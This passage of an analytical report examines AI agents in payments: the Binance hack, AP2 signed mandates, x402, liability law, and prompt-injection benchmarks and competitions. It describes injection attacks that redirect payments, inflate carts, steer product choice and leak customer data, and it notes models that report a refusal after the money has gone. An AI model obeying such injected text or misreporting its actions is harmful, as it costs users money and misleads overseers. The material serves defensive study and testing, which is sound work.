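Descriptions of the AI tool's role vary. Constantin first says that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but the article's timeline shows it helping them reach two engineers' systems nine days before the theft. Webindia123's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool* (2026) says the compromised computer and the tool gave the attackers access to other employees and to credentials for the wallet systems. This more limited description fits the timeline better. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

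The published accounts omit almost everything needed to classify the 20 October step, including what the tool was for, whether it was an agent that chose its own actions, and what permissions it had. The classification also depends on whether the attackers deceived a model or simply used the tool through the engineer's stolen access, which the accounts do not establish.

If the attackers placed misleading text where a model would read it, and the model used its tools as a result, this was an interaction risk like those created by indirect prompt injection. If they typed requests into the tool while logged in as the engineer, whether this was an interaction risk depends on the tool's permissions. If the tool could do only what the engineer could do, it just made the attack more convenient, and the underlying fault was the stolen access. If it could reach colleagues' machines when the engineer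 could not, it was a confused deputy, even if nobody deceived the model. Alternatively, the attackers may have exploited an ordinary software flaw in the tool, and the model played no part.

Binance has since rebuilt the tool. This is only weak evidence that the company found a flaw in it, because a company would probably rebuild any system that attackers had used. Binance plans to invite outside experts to review the incident but has given no timetable.

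In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the hack was novel because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. Segal describes the other steps as conventional, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission", and says none of them needed a model. Segal calls it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

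Segal is right to raise that question, since firms are giving such tools access to more and more of their systems. But Segal, whose company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, was relying on the public record, which doesn't yet show that the AI tool made a difference. Attackers who already controlled an engineer's work computer might have reached the other two by another route.

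On present evidence, the theft as a whole should not count as an interaction risk, though the 20 October step may turn out to be one. Segal identifies an excessive permission among the conventional steps. A credential for deploying software was on an engineer's device, and it apparently helped the attackers reach a service that could move billions of dollars. The principle of least privilege would have been a reason to restrict that credential even if Binance had never built an AI tool.

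## When a payment counts as authorised

The transfers out of Binance's wallets had valid signatures, although nobody at Binance wanted to make them. Payment systems generally treat any order with the right form and credentials as authorised.

This causes few problems when a person types the order into a banking app, because their intention, their decision, the payment message and the order the bank accepts as valid usually match. With an agent they can differ, because the user supplies the intention, the model makes the decision, a tool writes the message and the payment system checks it.

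Suppose the owner of the invoice agent lets it pay December's bills, up to €500 each. The firm owes the cleaning company €480. A fraudster sends an email in the cleaning company's name with a new account number, and the agent pays the €480 into that account.

| | In the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Pay the cleaning company what the firm owes it | The owner |
| Decision | Pay €480 to the account number in the latest email | The model, from the text in its context window |
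| Message | €480 from the firm to the fraudster's account | The tool call and the payment tool |
| Check | Valid credentials, and no more than €500 | The bank's rules and any limits the owner has set |

Here the decision differs from the intention, but the message matches the decision and passes the check. In the earlier €4.20 example, the model correctly decided to pay €420, but the message was wrong. Checking the credentials would not reveal either mistake, because neither affects them.

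A payment system could compare the message with the intention only if somebody wrote the intention down in a form software can check. Several companies are now trying to do this.

### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) stores what a user has authorised in cryptographically signed records called mandates. Anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed a mandate and that nobody has altered it since.

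AP2 has a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, which sets limits before the final purchase is known, or closed, which authorises one particular purchase or payment. If the user is present, they see the finished checkout and approve both it and the payment directly. If the user is absent, the process goes roughly like this.

1. The user signs open mandates. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, these can limit the merchants, the items, the budget, the payees, the means of payment, the amounts, the dates and how often the agent may pay. They also contain the agent's public key, which lets others check that the right agent is using them.
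2. The agent chooses a product and assembles a checkout with the merchant.
3. The agent approves closed mandates for that checkout and amount on the user's behalf.
4. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, receives the payment mandate and supplies a payment credential.
5. The merchant verifies that the checkout is the one it created, and asks its payment processor to take the money.
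6. The processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

The software that verifies the closed mandates compares them with the limits in the open ones. The check is deterministic, so a persuasive email can't change its result. But the check can enforce only the limits written into the open mandate.

### What a €500 limit lets through

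Let a be the amount of a payment and r the account that receives it. A mandate that limits only the amount accepts every payment in the set

A = {(a, r) : a ≤ 500}.

The payment of €480 to the fraudster is in A, so the payment system accepts it. If the owner also fixes the payee as c, the cleaning company's real account, the set becomes

A′ = {(a, r) : a ≤ 500 and r = c}.

The fraudster's account is not c, so the same payment now fails. The fraudster may still deceive the model, but the owner only has to phone the cleaning company and does not lose €480.

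A′ still contains payments that the owner doesn't want. The agent could pay €500 for a €480 bill, or pay the bill twice, unless the mandate also limits the total or the number of payments. The owner also has to get c from a reliable source, because copying it from a false invoice would authorise the fraudulent payment in advance. If the cleaning company does change banks, the agent can't pay it until the owner signs a new mandate.

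Fixing the payee works well for a firm that pays the same suppliers every month. It works less well for shopping, where the user often wants the agent to find a merchant. A shopper can still restrict the agent to a list of known shops, but then loses some of the benefit of having it search.

### Card networks and x402

Mastercard developed a similar record, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Louck, Dvir and Stulman point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) that showing what a user authorised helps to settle disputes but does not prevent a bad purchase. The card networks also issue tokens that stand in for a card number, so that an agent need not hold the number and the network can cancel the agent's access separately. In September, Adams reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) that Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing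 the risks of agents and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, is simpler. An agent requests something from a web server, such as market data. The server replies with 402, the web's standard code for "payment required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. This suits small, frequent purchases for which opening an account would be too much trouble. The process confirms that the agent paid for a request, but not that its user wanted the data, so any spending limit has to come from the agent's wallet or its connecting software.

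None of these was a settled standard by late 2026. In April, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and announced a version that supports payments without the user present (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a starting point for the alliance's own specifications. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes the mandates as an optional extension to UCP, another commerce protocol, active only when both the business and the shopping platform support it. Mao and colleagues reported that x402 had early users and a growing range of compatible software in early 2026, but no formal standard.

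### Attacks on AP2 shopping agents

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether hostile text could mislead an AP2 shopping agent without breaking the signatures. They built an agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and always asked it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary runs, no irrelevant product came first. When they put hostile text in one product's description, that product came first in all ten runs, and in six of them it clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten runs, a hostile user tried to get other customers' data, and the agent twice disclosed some.

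With so few runs, these rates are imprecise. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and two out of ten with a rate from about 6% to 51%. Ranking a product first also didn't complete a purchase, because the user still had to approve the cart. But the experiment does show that valid signatures provide little evidence of how the agent chose the product.

Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests of three attacks on Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They used fictional customers and text that a merchant could control.

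| What the attack changed | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 50 | 90% |
| What the signed cart contained | 50 | 56% |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chose | 90 | 73.3% |

The top two rates are for the Gemini Flash-Lite model that the sample code used, and the third is for its successor. The third attack worked only 23.3% of the time on the original model. The researchers also improved the attacks' wording over three rounds, during which the first attack's success rate rose from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than how often an average attempt would succeed.

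Mandates could not have prevented the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign. The attack on product choice used a misleading factual claim to move the agent from a cheaper product to a more expensive one, and contained no instruction for a model to ignore. The signed cart also matched the merchant's listing, so all 68 carts examined from successful attacks passed the researchers' checks for alterations.

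The attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across 17 Google models and was 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which often tried to verify the claim, for instance by checking availability with the merchant. But a protocol used by many companies can't rely on every user having a model that resists the attack.

AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's checks to the results of attacks that had succeeded on 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, which were like the one in the €480 example. A price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated payments, in which the agent had agreed to pay $401.35 for a product listed at $349. But the ceiling accepted all 597 carts that contained an unrequested extra, because the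 total had not changed.

The sample agent for purchases made with the user present left these limits empty, apparently relying on the user to notice anything wrong. A user would probably spot a strange account or an extra item, but would be less likely to notice that the agent had wrongly dismissed a cheaper product.

The weakness also affected Google's consumer assistant. When it fetched a web page containing one of four misleading claims, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the claim. It never did so with a control page without the claim, or in eight trials where the researchers pasted the strongest claim into the chat. The trials measured recommendations and involved no purchases. Google accepted the lookup of other users' payment methods as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the behaviour still occurred when the researchers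 wrote their paper.

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), tested what happens when agents also send the payments. Agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses, some of which used fake credentials, psychological persuasion or prompt injection to attract customers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the malicious businesses under prompt injection. No real money moved and the models are now old, but the results illustrate that a payment can go completely against a customer's interests and still be valid in the market's records.

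### Twelve paths from a fault to a loss

Mao and colleagues reviewed 142 works on agents in finance, including academic papers, protocol documents and industry reports. They identified 12 paths by which a fault in one layer of a system can cause harm in another. They counted a work as direct evidence if it contained a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experimental demonstration.

| Path | How the harm arises | Direct works |
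|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text leads the model to order a payment | 3 |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool leads to a bad decision | 3 |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes a payment after the model has decided correctly | 3 |
| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered component silently alters transactions | 2 |
| Prompt to key | Injected text gets past the protection around signing keys | 1 |
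| Agent to market | Another agent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation | 2 |
| Oracle to position | Small errors in a data feed gradually distort a portfolio | 2 |
| Identity to market | Fake identities gain trust and manipulate a market | 1 |
| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to avoid anti-money-laundering thresholds | 1 |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest evaluators release money held until a job is complete | 2 |
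| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | 1 |
| Regulation to integrity | A gap in regulation makes money laundering possible | 1 |

The €480 payment to the fraudster followed the path from prompt to transaction if the email gave the agent an instruction, or the path from tool to reasoning if it gave only a false account number. Either way, the agent's decision departed from the owner's intention. On the path from tool to transaction, the agent decides correctly but the message doesn't match that decision. Mao and colleagues recommend checking where data came from when a tool might mislead the model, and tying the payment to the original intention when a tool might alter the payment.

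They consider the first four paths in the table the most immediate risks, because these turn public text, tools or software components directly into authorised payments. They describe the paths from model to authorisation and from regulation to integrity as speculative. They also call the path from collusion to escrow speculative in one passage, but leave it out in another.

The number of direct works doesn't fully explain these judgements. The path from collusion to escrow has two, while three paths that the paper never calls speculative have fewer. But both works describe commerce protocols and don't report evaluators stealing money. One of the three works for the path from tool to reasoning is also a specification, for MCP. A specification can show that an attack is possible, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstration, and the paper's table doesn't separate the two. The list is most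 useful for deciding where to look for faults, and it doesn't show how often they occur.

### Getting the money back

A mistaken payment costs a firm less if the firm can reverse it. If an agent misdirects a share p of the firm's payments, each of amount a, and the firm recovers a share s of the misdirected money, its expected loss per payment is p × a × (1 − s). If the agent misdirected one in every thousand €480 payments, the firm would lose an average of 48 cents per payment with no recovery, and about 10 cents with 80% recovered.

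Card payments are the easiest to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a purchase through their bank, often for up to about 120 days, and the merchant can contest the claim. Who pays depends on the card network's rules. If the cardholder wins, the merchant usually bears the loss, so it may object strongly when the customer's own agent chose the wrong product.

With an instant bank transfer, the recipient can use the money within seconds, and within ten at most in the euro area. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but it usually needs the recipient's cooperation, and a fraudster may already have moved the money on. Banks therefore do more of their checking beforehand. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch. In the €480 example, the check would probably produce a warning. But if the bank sends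 the warning to the agent, it becomes more text for the model to weigh against the fraudster's email, so the connecting software should stop the payment and ask the owner.

Cryptocurrency offers no such procedure on the blockchain itself. Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that nobody can reverse a finalised transaction without violating the assumptions that keep the ledger consistent. Whoever holds the signing key controls the money, whereas a bank can withdraw a customer's login. Recovery is still sometimes possible because exchanges and some token issuers can freeze assets, as happened after the Binance theft, but a small firm that lost €480 would be unlikely to get the same effort.

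Reversibility matters particularly for agents because they can make many payments before anyone reviews them. An owner who checks the bank statement once a month can still dispute most card purchases, but is almost certainly too late to stop an instant transfer. The owner could set lower limits or require approval for payments that are hard to reverse.

### Who bears the loss

When a payer can't recover the money from the recipient, the law has to divide the loss among the payer, the banks and perhaps the agent's developer. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* says traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold" when agents act for users. The existing rules still apply, but they were written with people in mind.

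In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers from a bank account. The limit is $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card or login. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer did not benefit. But if a consumer gives a person access to the account and that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is generally liable for the transfers made before they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If courts apply this rule to agents, a consumer whose agent was deceived would usually bear the loss. It is unclear whether they will, because the rule concerns a "person" and an agent is software.

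A consumer would have a better case if the fraudster tricked the agent into revealing the login details and then made the transfer directly, because US rules treat transfers made with credentials obtained by fraud as unauthorised. The consumer's protection would depend on whether the fraudster or the agent sent the final order, even if the loss were the same.

Citi, PNC and Citizens told US customers in November that they are responsible for what an outside agent does in their accounts, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The notices don't settle who bears the loss, because consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, says newer types of fraud have already exposed gaps in the Act and that agent payments may expose more. Businesses have less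 protection. A US firm usually bears the loss from a fraudulent order if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm and the bank had agreed on.

Under EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and records showing that someone used the right credentials do not necessarily prove consent. These rules could help a customer whose agent clearly exceeded its limits. But if the customer signed a mandate for payments up to €500, the bank can point to the mandate as consent to the €480 payment. The law also treats a transfer as correctly executed with respect to the recipient if it went to the account number in the order. The owner meant to pay the cleaning company's real account, but the order gave a different number, so the firm would probably bear the loss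 unless its bank had failed to check the name.

EU rules also require strong authentication for most online payments, with a code linked to a particular amount and payee. That fits a closed mandate that the user approves in person. It is harder to reconcile with an open mandate that permits a range of amounts and payees, though some payments are exempt, such as those to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

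Britain has similar rules on consent, but gives more protection to people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most such victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The requirement protects consumers, charities and very small businesses, but excludes card and cryptocurrency payments.

The British rule applies when somebody deceives the customer into paying. If the fraudulent message went to the customer's agent, the customer may never have read it. It would be odd to protect a customer who acted on a false email but not one whose agent did, since the fraud and the loss are the same. But banks could reasonably object to covering losses from software that they neither chose nor tested. The rule also lets a bank refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, and nobody has established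 what that means for someone who delegated the decision. Letting an agent pay new payees without any limit might count as gross negligence, while strict limits on its payments would presumably count in the customer's favour.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk decision-makers at online retailers, calls liability an unresolved question that a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority will need to address.

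None of these payment rules clearly covers the agent's developer. A customer could sue the developer under a contract, but the contract will often limit the developer's liability. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses. Developers may therefore pay little when someone deceives their agents, even though they are best able to make agents harder to deceive.

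### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping by AI agents. The banks warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protection, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. They said customers were enthusiastic but feared that agents would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and did not know who would help them if this happened.

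The banks singled out agents that ask for card details and type them straight into websites, and agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They proposed that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, protect customers' data and explain more about how agents make decisions. These concerns are sensible, but the banks also have a commercial interest in keeping customers on payment methods they provide. Pizzolato (2026) noted in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that other payment companies were already moving ahead.

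PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports the proposal most relevant to authorisation, which is to keep an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do. In the €480 example, a mandate that limited only the amount would show that the payment was within the limit, while the owner's request would show that it was meant for the cleaning company. A bank could then see that the agent had gone wrong, but it would also need the fraudster's email to find out why. Collecting all this for every purchase would give banks and merchants a lot of private information, though the banks themselves have raised concerns about data.

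OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which the Reuters report named as promoters of AI shopping, do not seem to have replied publicly to the banks. Some are working on related standards. Members from Google and OpenAI were among the first chairs of the FIDO Alliance's working group on authentication for agents.

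## What tests of models and tests of agents show

The audit trail that the six banks proposed could eventually show how often agents misdirect real payments. For now, most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers attack agents and no real money moves. The same model can resist every attack in one test and fail against most attackers in another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

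### From testing a model to testing an agent

To test a model on its own, a researcher needs only prompts and a way to score the replies, such as checking whether the model refuses a forbidden request. A test of an agent also needs a small working environment, such as a mailbox with messages, a bank account with a balance, and tools that can change both. The researcher gives the agent an ordinary task, puts hostile text where the agent will read it, and specifies the attacker's goal.

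Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, write each test case as

σ = ⟨g, s₀, V⟩,

where g is the harmful outcome, s₀ is the starting state of the simulated world, and V is a program that examines what happened and returns 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. For the invoice agent, g might be a payment to a fraudster, s₀ a mailbox containing a false invoice, and V a search of the bank records for that payment. The program does not rely on the model's own account, since a model can announce a refusal after the money has gone, or report a payment that never went through.

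A good test also measures utility, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would look perfectly secure. The AI developer Reflection found a case close to this when it compared 11 models with public weights for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In one set of trials, attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 4.6% of the time, but the model completed only 21.7% of its tasks even without an attack.

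### AgentDojo and the rise from 11% to 81%

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, made this kind of test common. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In the simulated bank, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill or adjust a rent payment, while the attacker wants it to send money elsewhere or change the account's password. Each attacked scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, so the 97 tasks in the version that Reflection adapted produce 949 attacked scenarios.

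*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, including the bank, although nobody had designed them for those.

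The model and its tools were the same in both cases, and only the effort put into the attack changed. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the attacker. The 11% correctly measured how the model handled attacks already in circulation, but it was a poor guide to how the model would handle attacks from someone who had studied it.

CAISI also compared success rates across five attacker goals. The average was 57%, but some goals were much easier to achieve than others, and they differed even more in the damage they could do. One was to send a harmless email, and another was to steal and delete a user's largest files and demand a ransom. A firm that saw only the average would not know which of these attacks was more likely to succeed.

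### Two public competitions

Competitions can keep attacks up to date by paying participants to find new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their deployers' rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models and used simulated tools in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation tested at least once.

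The researchers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per kind of violation, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the kinds, depending on the model. With ten attempts per kind, the figure approached 100% for most models.

Participants' attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when placed in data that the agent read, compared with 5.7% when typed into the chat. For attacks aimed at forbidden actions rather than forbidden words, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Testing these models only through chat could therefore have badly underestimated how often agents built on them would take forbidden actions. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled experiment, but those choices alone can't easily explain a ninefold gap.

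The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% per user session, but dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives only about 3.4%.

A later competition, in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. In most scenarios, participants also had to stop the agent from revealing in its final answer what it had done. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

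These rates are far lower than those of the spring competition, partly because they are based on a stricter definition of success and count every attempt. Two conclusions in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* are more reliable: at least one attack succeeded against every model, and the models differed sharply.

### Results for 2026 models

In 2026, published success rates for attacks on agents ranged from 0% to over 90%. The highest, an average of 93.9%, comes from Feng and colleagues' attacks on four widely used agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. They measured it in their hardest setting, where the attacker wrote the user's messages as well as tampering with tool results. An attacker with that much control over the invoice agent could already give it orders as the owner.

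Most of the other figures come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. VentureBeat reported on the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and later on the one for Opus 4.8. The Decoder and TechFeed covered the results for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. The table also includes a result from outside Anthropic. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that drew up compliance documents.

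| Model | Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, an automated attacker that adapts, one attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
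| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Compliance documents | 10.7% on average |

Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in one row of the table and 7.03% in another, and human attackers working through a browser had a much higher success rate than either. Gray Swan's current benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces. It replaced a benchmark built from the spring 2025 competition, on which Claude models had become so resistant that their scores barely differed.

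Attacks succeed less often against Anthropic's newer models. On the current benchmark, with 15 attempts allowed, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The improvement was even more striking in the browser, where Opus 4.8 had been weakest and no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. It could be higher still for attacks developed specifically against Opus 5, like those CAISI developed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

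The success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 also varied by category. It was between 0% and 5% in four of the categories tested, so it must have been well above the 10.7% average in others.

Other developers' models are less consistent. In Reflection's main test, based on AgentDojo, attack success rates for the 11 models ranged from 0.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling. Reflection's own model, Beam, came eighth, at 3.1%, which makes the comparison easier to trust. These figures are all for one fixed attack message, but Gray Swan separately tested Beam with an automated attacker that could adapt and make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

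### What repetition does to a small rate

The earlier calculation for an attacker who retries cheaply is one case of a general formula. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is already about 50% after 69 attempts.

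Several tests measured repeated attempts directly, so their results can be compared with the formula's predictions. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, cited in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
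| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, current benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, current benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios in which attacks are not equally likely to succeed. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts that an attacker will have succeeded in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The actual figure is only 43%, because more attempts don't help in scenarios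 where the attack can't work. Differences in success rate between scenarios always make the formula overestimate.

A firm whose agent is in the vulnerable half faces an 87% chance of a successful attack after 100 attempts. The firm usually can't tell from the published average which half its agent is in.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a person who sees why one failed can improve the next. In the late 2025 competition, successes against several models became more frequent after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found strategies that worked and kept using them. A defender can also learn from earlier attempts and make later ones less likely to succeed, for example by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages.

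When many firms use the same agent, a single attack may succeed against all of them. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to 1,000 firms, with a 1% chance of success at each. If the outcomes are independent, about ten firms will lose money. If success depends entirely on the wording, there is a 1% chance that every firm loses money and a 99% chance that none does. The average is ten firms in both cases, but in the second a bank or insurer would need to prepare for losses at all 1,000. Real attacks probably fall between these cases, since the same model can respond differently to the same text. An attack that works on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models.

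### How much depends on the model and how much on the setup

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) isolated the model's contribution in *Breaking Agent Backbones* by freezing an agent at a single step. Because a model works only from its context window, they could insert an attack into a saved copy of the window, give the same text to 34 models and compare the outputs. They called the resulting benchmark b³.

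They collected 194,331 different attacks through an online game and kept the 210 most effective. These targeted ten simulated applications, each with three levels of protection. Every model faced each relevant attack five times at each level, and each output received a score s between 0 and 1 for how far it achieved the attacker's aim. With 30 combinations of application and protection, and 21 attacks on each, a model's vulnerability score is

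V = (1 / 3,150) × Σ s,

where the sum covers all 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 outputs.

Larger models were not meaningfully more secure than smaller ones. Letting a model reason before answering usually improved security, except in the smallest models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the most secure at all three levels of protection, which suggests that resistance to attack is partly a property of the model that stays stable across agents. However, the rankings changed with the type of task, so a model that was good at resisting attacks on its written answers was not necessarily as good at resisting attacks on its tool calls.

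Bazinska and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models resist attacks conflicts with the results of the spring 2025 competition, where Zou and colleagues saw little consistent benefit from reasoning. A later comparison modestly supports the finding. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% worked with it.

b³ varies only the model, so it can't show how much the rest of the agent matters. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a hostile document, or how an attack spreads through later steps and other software. It also doesn't measure utility.

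Reflection's experiment comes closer to answering the question because it varied both the model and part of the setup. Reflection ran every model in the same connecting software, first without defensive instructions and then with a short policy telling the agent to treat tool results as data. It did this on two sets of tasks, one from AgentDojo and one from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of the same kind. The table gives attack success rates for six of the 11 models.

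| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no policy | AgentDojo tasks, policy | AgentDyn tasks, no policy | AgentDyn tasks, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

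The substitution test described earlier can be applied to the AgentDojo tasks. Replacing Inkling with Kimi K3 lowers the rate of harm from 43.4% to zero, and keeping Inkling but changing the instructions lowers it to 1.1%. Either change removes almost all the harm, so the harm depends on the combination of model and instructions.

For the same reason, nobody can divide the risk into a percentage from the model and a percentage from the setup. The rates for Inkling and Kimi K3 differ by 43.4 percentage points without the policy and by 1.1 with it. The effect of the tasks and tools also varies by model. Muse Glimmer's rate rose from 3.0% to 17.0% between the two sets of tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 17.9% to 10.0%.

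The late 2025 competition produced a similar pattern. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often on agents that called tools (4.82%) than on those that operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%). But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often when it operated a computer (16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it called tools). A developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro who relied on the overall averages would have misjudged which setting was most vulnerable.

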